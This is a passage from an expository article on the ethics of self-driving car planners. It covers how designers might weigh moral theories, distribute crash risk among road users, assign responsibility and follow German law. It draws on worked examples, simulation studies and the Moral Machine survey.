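Goodall had already raised the problem with two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet does less harm but discourages people from wearing helmets. Evans and colleagues point out that hitting the other rider is also uncomfortable, because the car would seem to be punishing someone for breaking the law. A planner that ignored helmets would avoid both problems, but more riders would die than if it always hit the one with the helmet. Suppose, using invented numbers,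 that a collision would kill a rider with a helmet 20% of the time and a rider without one 40% of the time. Ignoring helmets would then kill a rider 30% of the time on average, which is one more death for every ten such collisions. If these collisions are as rare as Leben thinks, this seems a small enough increase to accept in order to avoid targeting people for being careful.

### Not knowing which theory is right

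Designers may be unsure which theory to use, or even which formula best represents a theory. *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) describes a simulated car with five ethical settings. One of them, based on Rawls, favours manoeuvres that involve fewer people and less severe crashes. Leben's algorithm, also based on Rawls, ignores the number of people unless there is a tie, and the contractarian formula of de Moura and colleagues starts from equality.

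In Millan Blanquel's first scenario, the car turned left under all five ethical settings. In the second, it stayed on course under the utilitarian setting but turned left to avoid pedestrians under the Kantian and altruist settings.

One response is to give every theory some influence, an idea that Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim explored for self-driving cars in a 2017 book chapter. A designer assigns each theory *i* a credence *C*ᵢ, which is the probability that it is correct, and the car chooses the action with the highest weighted score:

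$$\max_a\ \sum_i C_i\,W_i(a)$$

Here *W*ᵢ(*a*) is how good action *a* is according to theory *i*. This resembles an ordinary decision under risk, where a car weighs a pedestrian's possible positions by their probabilities. But the harms are measured on the same scale wherever the pedestrian is, while each theory has its own scale.

Leben's example shows how much this matters. If utilitarianism scores each action by the expected number of survivors, it prefers swerving by 3.97 − 1.19 = 2.78. If maximin scores each action by the lowest chance of survival, it prefers braking by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. With credence *C* in maximin, the car brakes only if

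$$0.04\,C>2.78\,(1-C)$$

so *C* must be above 98.6%. A designer who was 95% sure of maximin would build a car that acted as a utilitarian. But multiplying all the maximin scores by 69.5 would make the two preferences equally strong, and the car would then brake if *C* were above 50%. This multiplication doesn't change how maximin ranks any two actions, so the theory itself gives no reason to prefer one scale to the other.

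Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues, in *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, test this approach on simulated trolley problems with three theories. They have to choose how each theory scores the possible actions. Utilitarianism gives −1 for every person harmed. Deontology gives −4 for pushing a large man onto the track and nothing for deaths that the agent merely allows. If the designer has 50% credence in each of these two theories and adds their weighted scores, pushing the man scores −2.5 and letting *X* people die scores −*X*/2. Pushing him is therefore better if it saves more than five people. With a deontological penalty of −40, pushing him would have to save more than 41. An absolute ban would need an infinite penalty, which would decide every case it applied to even if the designer thought the theory almost certainly false.

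Voting is one way to avoid comparing the scores directly. Pradhan and colleagues describe two methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence. In Nash voting, each theory has a limited supply of votes for the actions it favors. A theory gains no extra influence when the stakes are higher according to that theory, and an action that every theory ranks second can't win. Variance voting rescales the scores so that every theory's scores vary by the same amount on average. A theory then has more influence when its scores for the actions differ by an unusually large amount, and a compromise can win.

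Pradhan and colleagues found that variance voting worked better. But their test had a trolley and a few simple choices, so it is weak evidence of how either method would work in traffic. Variance voting also replaces one assumption about scale with another, that every theory has equally much at stake on average. A utilitarian and someone who cares only about a few absolute duties might both deny this. The average also depends on which situations the designer includes, so adding thousands of routine lane changes could alter the car's choice in a crash.

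Furey and Hill suggest using each moral theory where it works best, just as physicists use general relativity for planets and quantum mechanics for particles, although the two theories are inconsistent. A car's program could follow what they call an "ugly disjunctive rule", which applies different principles to different cases. For example, it might minimise expected deaths in general but ignore whether people are wearing seat belts or helmets. This avoids the need for a common scale, but designers would have to decide where each principle applies. They could not check those decisions against measurements, as physicists can, and would have to rely largely on the intuitions about particular crashes that Königs distrusts.

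Bogosian, whose proposal Pradhan and colleagues summarise, would base the credences on expert opinion. Experts could estimate how likely maximin is to be correct, but a designer still wouldn't know how many expected survivors to give up to raise one person's chance of survival from 1% to 5%.

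## Sharing risk in ordinary driving

A self-driving car rarely has to choose between crashes, but on every trip it shifts risk from one person to another, as in the earlier example of a car driving between a cyclist and a truck. Crash totals don't always show this shift. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that a system designed to minimise crashes may move danger from vehicle occupants onto vulnerable road users.

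Geisslinger and colleagues tried to make the sharing of risk explicit in a planner described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The planner uses the same method in everyday driving as in an emergency.

### From many trajectories to one

The planner repeats four steps ten times a second. It first generates trajectories by combining various sideways movements with various speeds along the road. For each trajectory, it then calculates the risk to every road user it has detected, using the bell-curve predictions and the logistic harm model described earlier.

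In the second step, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. The lowest level contains trajectories the car could not physically drive. The next contains those with a collision on the planned path, the third contains those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and the highest contains the valid ones. The planner considers only the highest level that contains any trajectories, so the levels work like a strict ranking of rules.

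When checking the limit for the self-driving car itself, the planner combines the risks *R*ᵢ of colliding with different road users:

$$R=1-\prod_i(1-R_i)$$

Three separate risks of 0.01, for example, give a combined risk of about 0.03.

In the third step, the car assigns each remaining trajectory a cost, which is the sum of its risk, comfort and mobility costs, or the risk cost alone if no trajectory is valid. The car follows the lowest-cost trajectory for a tenth of a second, then starts again.

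The risk cost combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

The weights *w* determine how much each principle matters. For *n* road users, the first three terms are

$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|,\qquad J_M=\Big(\max_i H_i\Big)^{\gamma}$$

*J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk, so minimising it also minimises the total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle. *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between two people, and represents equality. *J*<sub>M</sub> is the maximin term, which depends on the greatest possible harm, however unlikely. Risk is harm multiplied by its probability, which is usually small, so harm is usually much larger than risk. The exponent *γ* shrinks the harm to a similar size. The last term, *J*<sub>R</sub>, is a discount for responsibility.

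Geisslinger and colleagues use averages so that the balance between the principles doesn't depend on how many people are nearby. But averaging makes the balance between risk and everything else depend on that number. Suppose a pedestrian faces a risk of 0.03 and two other people face none. The average is 0.01. If the car then detects 27 more people standing safely behind a barrier, the average falls to 0.001, although the pedestrian is in as much danger as before. The equality term shrinks in the same way. The mobility penalty for slowing down stays the same, so the car may now accept more danger to the pedestrian to save the same amount of time. Using sums instead of averages would avoid this. It would also make the car more cautious wherever many people are at risk, which seems reasonable.

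### How each principle goes wrong

Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles because each one gives bad answers by itself. They illustrate this for equality in their 2021 framework, which they published before the planner. On one trajectory, two people will certainly die. On the second, one person has a 1% chance of a harm of 0.01 and the other faces no risk. Under the equality principle, the first trajectory is better because both people face the same risk.

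In their example for maximin, the car can either expose one person to a 1% chance of a harm of 1 and leave a group of any size unhurt, or inflict a harm of 0.99 on everybody for certain. Maximin chooses the second option, even if the group contains a thousand people, because the worst possible harm is 0.99 instead of 1.

One problem with minimising total risk is that it can put all the danger on one person, as an example in Geisslinger's thesis shows. One option gives one person a 50% chance of a harm of 1 and leaves another person safe. The other gives each of them a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The total risks are 0.5 and 0.6, so under the Bayes principle the car takes the first option, although the second would add only 0.1 to the total and make the worst injury less severe.

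In the trolley problem, if the planner counts only the six potential victims, only the Bayes principle, which minimises total risk, distinguishes between killing one person and killing five. The greatest harm is 1 either way. Equality is also tied, because one dead person and five survivors form five unequal pairs, as do five dead people and one survivor. Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that any positive weight on total risk makes the car kill the one. If the planner also counts an unhurt passenger in the car, there are six unequal pairs when one person dies and ten when five do, so equality also favours killing the one.

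Comparing the car's own risk with other people's also creates a counting problem. The car can add up its risk of colliding with everyone around it, but for each of them it can estimate only the risk of a collision with the car. Its own risk therefore looks too high relative to theirs, and an equality term would tend to protect the car at their expense. Geisslinger solves this by comparing the risks from each possible collision separately, without adding up the car's own.

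A mixture of principles can still have the faults of the individual principles. Suppose a cyclist has a risk of 0.02 and a driver has a risk of 0.01. The average is 0.015 and the difference is 0.01, so the total is 0.025 if both principles have a weight of 1. If the car moves closer to the driver without helping the cyclist, so that both have a risk of 0.02, the average rises to 0.02 but the difference falls to zero. The total falls to 0.02, so a planner that minimizes it would endanger the driver for nobody's benefit.

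The same thing can happen with any number of people. A slight increase in the lowest individual risk lowers the combined cost whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. This is levelling down, which also affected the egalitarian formula of de Moura and colleagues. A planner could prevent it by discarding any trajectory that raises somebody's risk without lowering anyone else's or improving the car's progress or comfort.

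### The parked van in numbers

In the earlier example of the parked van, two cues raised the probability *q* that a pedestrian was about to step out, first to 0.27 and then to 0.42. To see how the planner would respond, we need some numbers for the two manoeuvres. (All of them are invented.)

If someone steps out and the car brakes in its lane, it hits them with probability 0.4 and causes a harm of 0.3. If it swerves, the probability falls to 0.04, but the harm rises to 0.5 because the car is travelling faster. Swerving also has a 0.05 probability of hitting the oncoming car, whether or not there is a pedestrian. That collision would cause a harm of 0.4 to the other driver and 0.3 to the self-driving car's passenger.

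| | Brake, *q* = 0.27 | Swerve, *q* = 0.27 | Brake, *q* = 0.42 | Swerve, *q* = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to pedestrian | 0.0324 | 0.0054 | 0.0504 | 0.0084 |
| Risk to oncoming driver | 0 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Risk to passenger | 0 | 0.0150 | 0 | 0.0150 |
| Total risk | 0.0324 | 0.0404 | 0.0504 | 0.0434 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.0216 | 0.0097 | 0.0336 | 0.0077 |
| Greatest harm | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

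The total risk is 0.12*q* for braking and 0.02*q* + 0.035 for swerving. The two are equal when

$$0.12\,q=0.02\,q+0.035,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=0.35$$

A car that minimises total risk would therefore brake after the first cue and swerve after the second. The second cue was only that the oncoming car had slowed down, so slight evidence about another person's driving can change whom the self-driving car puts at risk.

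Equality favours swerving at both probabilities, because braking puts all the risk on the pedestrian. It favours swerving whenever *q* is above about 0.14, even though swerving at 0.15 would more than double the total risk.

Under maximin, the car brakes at both probabilities, because the worst harm from braking is 0.3 and the worst from swerving is 0.5. At a probability of 0.42, the pedestrian has about a 17% chance of the 0.3 harm if the car brakes and a 1.7% chance of the 0.5 harm if it swerves. Most people in the pedestrian's position would surely prefer that the car swerve.

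If the three principles have equal weights, the decision depends on the exponent *γ*:

| Exponent *γ* | Choice at *q* = 0.27 | Choice at *q* = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Brake | Brake |
| 6 | Brake | Swerve |
| 8 | Swerve | Swerve |

Geisslinger describes *γ* as an empirical factor that brings the maximin cost into a range similar to that of the other costs. Here *γ* has as much influence as the weights. Anyone who wants the public to decide how much the worst-off should count would have to fix *γ* first, or the answers would have no definite meaning.

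### A discount for responsibility

In the parked van example so far, the pedestrian's risk has counted as much as anyone else's, even though the pedestrian may have created the danger. According to a summary by Geisslinger and colleagues, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that when an accident becomes inevitable, a fair decision must consider how far each person is morally responsible for creating the risky situation.

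The planner does this by subtracting part of a responsible person's risk:

$$J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i,\qquad 0\le r_i<1$$

Here *r*ᵢ is person *i*'s degree of responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues base it partly on traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside the reachable set of a road user's lawful movements, that road user is responsible for it. They also consider who had room to act, so a driver who runs into the car in front bears responsibility. Everyone in a motor vehicle also gets a small value of *r* that depends on the vehicle's mass, because heavy vehicles cause most of the danger on the road.

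They justify the discount on grounds of fairness and because pedestrians might otherwise learn to step in front of self-driving cars on purpose, knowing the cars will stop. The second reason is weak because, as Leben said about seat belts, such conflicts are too rare to change how people behave.

The 2022 formula also has a mathematical problem. It averages the risks in *J*<sub>B</sub> but adds them up in *J*<sub>R</sub>, so the overall weight on person *i*'s risk, leaving equality aside, is

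$$w_B\Big(\frac{1}{n}-r_i\Big)$$

With three road users, anyone with a responsibility above one-third has a negative weight, so the planner would lower its cost by putting them in more danger. Geisslinger recognises this problem in his thesis and writes that the aim is not to punish people. He also divides *J*<sub>R</sub> by *n*, which changes the weight to *w*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *r*ᵢ)/*n* and keeps it positive.

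With the corrected formula, a responsible pedestrian at the parked van raises the threshold for swerving from 0.35 to

$$q=\frac{0.35}{1-r}$$

If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.7, so the car brakes even after the second cue. A responsibility of 0.17 is enough to reverse the choice at 0.42. These figures leave out the small discount for people in vehicles. Geisslinger leaves the values of *r* for future research, but suggests they should depend on how serious the violation is, so that running a red light counts for more than failing to signal.

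A self-driving car will often be unable to determine who is responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues cite Kauppinen's point that moral responsibility can be arbitrarily complex, and contrast a pedestrian who runs into the street carelessly with one who is running for their life. Geisslinger adds that a driver may swerve to avoid a vehicle outside the self-driving car's sensor range. The software would then classify that driver as at fault for a sensible reaction. Young children are an even harder case because they often break traffic rules but bear little or no moral responsibility.

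Discounting a jaywalker's risk also makes the car less likely to slow down for them, because the planner adds risk to its penalties for discomfort and lost mobility. Geisslinger intends the discount to matter only when the car has to trade one person's risk against another's. People who are partly to blame for a danger may have reason to bear more of it than an innocent bystander, but that doesn't justify hitting them to give someone else a smoother ride. The planner could use the full risk when it weighs safety against comfort and mobility, and the discounted risk only when it compares people's risks.

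### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic scenes. The scenes cover cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some reproduce recorded traffic, while others are artificial and designed to be dangerous. The researchers compared their planner with a "selfish" one that minimises only the self-driving car's risk and a "standard" one that ignores risk.

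Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both considered risk, and both reduced it for everyone. The self-driving car's risk was similar under both, but the ethical planner gave other people much lower risks, especially pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the car's rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars because collisions hurt them more.

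In the simulated crashes, road users outside the car suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, so the crash results support the ethical planner less than the risk estimates do. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The discrepancy is a reason for caution about the main result, because the ethical planner minimises a function based on its own risk estimates and would be expected to do well on those estimates.

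The test has other limits. All the principles had equal weights, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. The collision probabilities covered only errors in prediction. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the self-driving car. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore left out the responsibility principle, so the simulation provides no evidence about its effects.

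Geisslinger later tested the maximum acceptable risk on the same number of scenarios, with weights from a survey instead of equal weights. The table gives the total harm from all crashes, on the scale where the worst possible injury to one person counts as 1.

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm |
|---|---|
| No limit | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.00 |
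| 1 in a million | 12.73 |

The limit of one in 100,000 reduced harm by 21%, but the strictest limit did slightly worse. Geisslinger suggests that slowing down or stopping can cause crashes in a simulation where nobody else reacts. The 0.73 increase in harm is also less than the harm of one worst-case injury, so it may be due to chance. The cost function mainly determined how harm was divided between the car and other road users, and the limit had little effect.

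### Can a planner mix moral principles?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary of the published criticism in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, some of the planner's principles have lost their original context and may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

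The first complaint seems right about maximin. Rawls argued that a society's basic institutions should give priority to its least advantaged members, those with the worst prospects in life. The planner instead gives priority to whoever might suffer the greatest harm in the next few seconds. This may be a good idea, but Rawls's argument doesn't show that it is.

The parked van illustrates the second complaint, because equality favours swerving while maximin favours braking. Geisslinger and colleagues could reply that this is why they use several principles. They compare their approach with proposals for allocating donated organs, which also combine helping the worst-off, maximising benefits and treating people equally. Anyone who thinks several things matter morally should expect them to conflict sometimes.

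But resolving the conflict one way rather than the other requires a reason. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides of an older dispute about this in medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress base their approach on four principles, including doing no harm and respecting patients' choices. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser object that a list of principles without a unifying theory gives doctors no guidance when the principles conflict. A planner with weights avoids the practical problem because it always produces an answer, but the philosophical problem remains because the quality of that answer depends on the reasons for the weights.

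In his thesis, submitted in October 2023, Geisslinger defends the planner in general terms. He writes that philosophers want internally consistent theories, whereas engineers try to improve on what already exists, and he presents the planner as a first suggestion. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect solution, but a less convincing one to Kirchmair and Paulo, because we can't tell whether a new way of sharing risk is an improvement without deciding what counts as fairer.

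### Risk from other people's viewpoints

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the self-driving car's information, when other people have different information. Suppose the car passes through a slower vehicle's blind spot while overtaking, then cuts in ahead. The car may calculate with high confidence that there is enough room, while the other driver is taken by surprise.

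The harm model in Geisslinger's planner gives a pedestrian and a driver different values for the same crash, so Tolksdorf and colleagues are wrong when they also write that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. However, the planner does not estimate how uncertain other people are about the self-driving car's movements.

Their own planner makes this estimate. It assumes that others expect the car to follow its planned trajectory, but with some uncertainty. It then calculates an "egoistic" risk cost from the car's viewpoint and an "altruistic" one from everyone else's. The "collective" cost is the average of the two:

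$$J_{\text{collective}}=\tfrac12\,(J_{\text{egoistic}}+J_{\text{altruistic}})$$

They tested the three costs on 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. Since nobody has a good model of how well other drivers can predict a self-driving car, they set the uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. The egoistic planner doesn't use this setting, so each scenario needed seven runs, one with the egoistic planner and three with each of the other two.

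The collective planner reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, depending on the uncertainty. The self-driving car's own risk cost rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show on their own that the trade-off was worthwhile, but the combined risk cost was also equal or lower in every comparison. The purely altruistic planner had the highest combined risk cost because it put the self-driving car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

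The collective planner also drove about as far in the available time, with an average distance always within 2% of the egoistic planner's. At T-junctions, it tended to let another vehicle pass before turning, while the egoistic planner tended to turn first. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, but waited for a larger gap when it was moderate or high.

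Tolksdorf and colleagues regard this as a kind of self-reflection that would make self-driving cars more socially acceptable. It could also be dangerous, because a driver looking at a phone may seem to have a clear view of the car, and a planner that assumed the driver could predict its movements would merge into the narrow gap. The planner would have to be cautious in estimating other people's uncertainty.

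The simulation can't show how much other people's uncertainty matters for safety, because the simulated drivers never reacted to the car. Surprising a driver is dangerous mainly because the driver may brake or swerve. The study therefore shows that a planner can take other viewpoints into account while losing little progress, but not that doing so would prevent crashes.

### Learning to limit risk

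The planners so far calculate the cost of each option while driving. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead train a model to keep risk low. Their system, EthicAR, uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions lead to higher rewards. "Safe" reinforcement learning adds a separate limit on a cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\,J(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)\le\eta$$

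Here *π* is the policy, *J* is its expected total reward, *D* is its expected total cost and *η* is the limit on that cost. The reward covers ordinary driving goals such as speed, progress and smoothness. The cost is the weighted sum of Geisslinger's Bayes, equality and maximin terms, and leaves out the responsibility term. During training, the software penalizes this cost and increases the penalty whenever the policy exceeds the limit. Designers therefore choose how much total cost to allow rather than how much progress a unit of risk is worth.

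This limit is looser than Geisslinger's maximum acceptable risk, which applies to each trajectory. Because *D* is an average over many possible drives, a policy can be dangerous on a few of them and still meet the limit if it is very safe on the rest.

The trained model sets a sideways position, a speed and a duration of up to two seconds for the manoeuvre. Conventional software then plans a smooth path and steers the car along it. The model keeps a record of recent events, which helps it predict what other road users will do. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so Li and Okhrin made the training software replay the most informative experiences more often.

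The reward still contains some ethical choices. Reaching the destination earns 25 points, while hitting a vehicle loses 10 and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15. Leaving the road also loses 15, so the reward penalizes driving off an empty road as much as running someone over. Only the cost function and its limit distinguish between the two.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public dataset of recorded traffic and tested it on 75 others. The table shows average risks at the strictest limit, 0.6, alongside those of a baseline model trained with no risk cost.

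| Risk cost used in training | Risk to the self-driving car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| The car's own risk ("selfish") | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk ("ethical") | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical version was safer for everyone, including the self-driving car. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car, because traffic is interactive. This is plausible, since a collision usually endangers both parties. But the ethical cost includes equality and maximin terms that the selfish one lacks, so the same limit of 0.6 may have been stricter for the ethical version. At a limit of 1, the risk to the car was lower with the selfish version (0.025) than with the ethical one (0.031).

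The result also depended on the training method, because an ethical cost function doesn't guarantee ethical driving if the model fails to learn from it. Without the memory, the ethical version put others at more risk than the selfish one at the strictest limit (0.213 compared with 0.158).

In one test scenario, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, with heavy traffic in the opposite lane. The baseline model tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room, while EthicAR stayed behind. Its cost function gave cyclists no special priority, though the harm model predicts worse injuries for them than for people in cars.

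The biggest weakness is how Li and Okhrin calculate the probability of a collision. Their software first checks whether the car's planned path overlaps the other road user's most likely path. If it doesn't, the software sets the probability to zero. EthicAR would therefore assign zero risk to the unpredictable cyclist in the earlier example, who had a 7% chance of being in the car's way.

If the paths do overlap, the probability is

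$$p=e^{-D_m^2/2}$$

where *D*<sub>m</sub> is the distance between the two positions, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. Suppose that the centres of two cars are predicted to be 2 metres apart, one behind the other. Cars are more than 2 metres long, so this is a collision. If the standard deviation is 2 metres, the formula gives a probability of 61%. If it is half a metre, the collision is almost certain, but the formula gives 0.03%. More confidence that the cars will collide can therefore make the estimated risk much lower.

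Li and Okhrin used these probabilities both to train and to compare the models. In their results, the ethical version did best on this measure, but a fair test would recalculate the risks with a formula that accounts for vehicle size, and would also count collisions.

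## Who sets the values: law, surveys and human feedback

Somebody has to choose how much weight Li and Okhrin's cost function gives to equality and where to set the limit on risk, because a better estimate of collision probability would not settle either question. Somebody also has to order the rules in a rulebook and decide how much credence each moral theory deserves. Lawmakers could make these choices, the public could make them through surveys, or a model could learn the values from people's judgements.

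### The German ethics code

Germany's transport minister appointed a commission in 2016 to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional court judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, car industry executives and a bishop. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules. Under these rules, manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas don't arise. If one does, the car must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people. It must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

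The commission knew that the rule about property could go wrong. Hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and some crashes could cut off a region's electricity. It kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

The commission forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". It reasons that before anyone knows who will be in danger, programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be in everyone's interest, including that of the people the car eventually kills. The commission compares this with vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers the risk for all. The argument applies only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

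This condition is hard to meet. Suppose a car must hit either three people walking together or one person walking alone, and that without special programming it would be equally likely to hit either. For someone equally likely to be any of the four, sparing the larger group cuts the risk of being hit from 50% to 25%. But for someone who always walks alone, it raises the risk from 50% to 100%. Program B in the example by Awad and colleagues also fails the condition, because nearly all of its benefit goes to passengers, though Program A comes much closer to meeting it.

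The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. It would therefore presumably forbid a self-driving version of Foot's tram from turning towards the man on the second track, who is safe until it turns. If several people are already in immediate danger, the commission thinks it may be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people, but its members could not agree on this point and asked for further study.

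In the commission's view, passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves for others, but people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. Someone sitting outside a café is clearly uninvolved, but the rule is less clear about a pedestrian crossing the road.

### What became law

Germany made part of this code binding in 2021 by adding new sections to its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry. Section 1e requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

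- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each one is, and human life has the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) points out that the act includes neither the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to save the larger number. A 2022 ordinance added the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first. Under the rule, if a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not rank those people's protection below that of the occupants.

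Kirchmair suggests that lawmakers avoided the question of numbers partly because the commission was divided. Germany's constitution also makes human dignity inviolable, and most German legal scholars think this forbids weighing lives against each other. In 2006, the constitutional court used similar reasoning in a ruling about hijacked planes, holding that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. Kirchmair argues that this need not bind other countries. He thinks the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid a car from saving the larger group, and that the state's duty to protect life may even favour this.

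He also argues that lawmakers must decide, because otherwise manufacturers will. Older legal cases offer little guidance, because excusing one driver after a crash doesn't settle how to program a fleet. In 1915, for example, the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and will kill somebody whether he steers left, right or straight ahead. Kohler asked whether the law should punish the driver for his choice, and answered "certainly not".

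The act still contained the dilemma clause after it was amended in May 2026. A 2026 paper from the Bundestag's research service describes Germany as a pioneer in legislation on automated driving. Germany also accepts cars with an EU type approval under a 2022 regulation. Swiss rules from 2025 require automated driving systems to have functions for avoiding accidents. This general duty would not by itself rule out any of the ethical planners described so far.

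*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert report for the European Commission, recommends managing dilemmas through principles for distributing risk, without prescribing exactly what a car should do in each crash. It also recommends that cars help redress the inequality between well-protected and vulnerable road users. These recommendations are not binding, but they suit planners that distribute risk, such as the one by Geisslinger and colleagues.

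### Which models the German rules exclude

The table applies the German rules to some of the models described earlier. Some of these interpretations are debatable, and as far as the sources show, no court has tested them.

| Model | Likely result under the German rules |
|---|---|
| Ranking road users partly by age (Evans and colleagues' example) | Excluded, because it weighs lives by a personal characteristic |
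| Minimising only the self-driving car's own risk | Excluded, because it ranks people outside below the occupants |
| Adding property damage to injuries and deaths | Excluded if enough property damage can outweigh a life |
| Breaking traffic law at a price in order to continue a journey | Excluded unless a human supervisor approves the manoeuvre |
| Minimising total risk to people | Allowed by the act, but the commission would forbid sacrificing someone who was safe |
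| Maximin or equality of risk | Allowed, if personal characteristics play no part |
| Braking in the lane | Allowed |

The restriction on breaking traffic law matters most in everyday driving. Thornton's test car could cross a double yellow line to pass an obstruction, with a penalty set by its designers. Under section 1e, a car that can continue only by breaking traffic law must stop in a safe state. The car then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who may approve it. This rule covers continuing a journey, so it doesn't settle whether a car may cross a solid line in an emergency to avoid a pedestrian.

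The car must also check any manoeuvre that the supervisor orders, and refuse any that would endanger people. Such a rule might have helped when a remote agent wrongly told the Waymo in Austin that the school bus had no active signals, but only if the car had still treated the signals as possibly active after the agent's answer.

Using age to predict injuries is harder to classify. The Library of Congress's English summary (2021) gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of the forbidden characteristics, but the clause itself has no such list. A planner that used age only to predict injuries would still give older people more room because of their age, so a regulator could reasonably forbid it.

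It is also unclear how much danger triggers the clause. The German text refers to *Gefährdung*, or endangerment, which is broader than certain death. If a tiny chance of death counts, the clause applies whenever a car chooses its position between a cyclist and a truck. Applying it that broadly would be sensible for personal characteristics, since a car that routinely gave women more room than men would be as objectionable as one that spared women over men in a crash.

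### Why the law might come first

The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright argues that designers should follow public law in disputed cases even when they disagree with it. Wright draws on Kant's political philosophy, which is less familiar in this debate than his ban on treating people merely as means. People can reasonably disagree about whose rights should give way when rights conflict. If they are moral equals, nobody's private opinion has authority over anyone else, so only public institutions under laws that everyone could consent to can settle the dispute without one side imposing its will on the other. Wright makes an exception for laws that clearly violate people's equality, such as one that creates a caste system.

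Wright applies this to the two best-known trolley cases. The law already forbids pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, so a robot must not do it, even if its manufacturer believes saving five people would justify it. The driver of Foot's tram, by contrast, has a legal duty of care towards the people on both tracks, and the law hasn't settled which duty prevails. The manufacturer of a self-driving tram might be liable for deliberately killing the one if the tram turned, or for a defective design that killed the five if it stayed on course. Wright thinks that when no principle of justice resolves such a conflict, the machine may minimise harm, provided a reasonable legal argument supports the choice.

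This is a good reason not to let manufacturers choose their own values where the law is clear. It is less helpful in deciding whether to save the larger group, because the German act has no rule on that. Wright's fallback would save the larger group, while the commission would not let a car sacrifice one person for several. Wright could reply that the commission only gave advice. But a German lawyer could answer that the constitution's protection of human dignity is law and already forbids the sacrifice, so people who agree that the law comes first can still disagree about how to program the car.

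Some of the Moral Machine's creators proposed automating moral decisions by aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas. Wright rejects this because majorities have often held terrible views, as in the slaveholding American South. Even when a majority is right, Wright argues, its authority in a democracy depends on safeguards that an online poll lacks, such as equal rights, elected representatives and fair procedures.

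### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups. The visitor decided whether it should stay on course or swerve. More than two million people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. Awad and colleagues published the main results in 2018.

The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the characters' ages and whether they were crossing legally. To separate the factors, the researchers calculated an "average marginal component effect" for each. For age, it is

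$$\text{effect of age}=P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young})-P(\text{spared}\mid\text{old})$$

averaged over the other details of the dilemmas. Suppose that participants spare young characters 70% of the time and old ones 30% of the time. The effect is then 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) The same figure could arise if everyone leaned slightly towards the young, or if 40% of people always saved the young and the other 60% ignored age completely.

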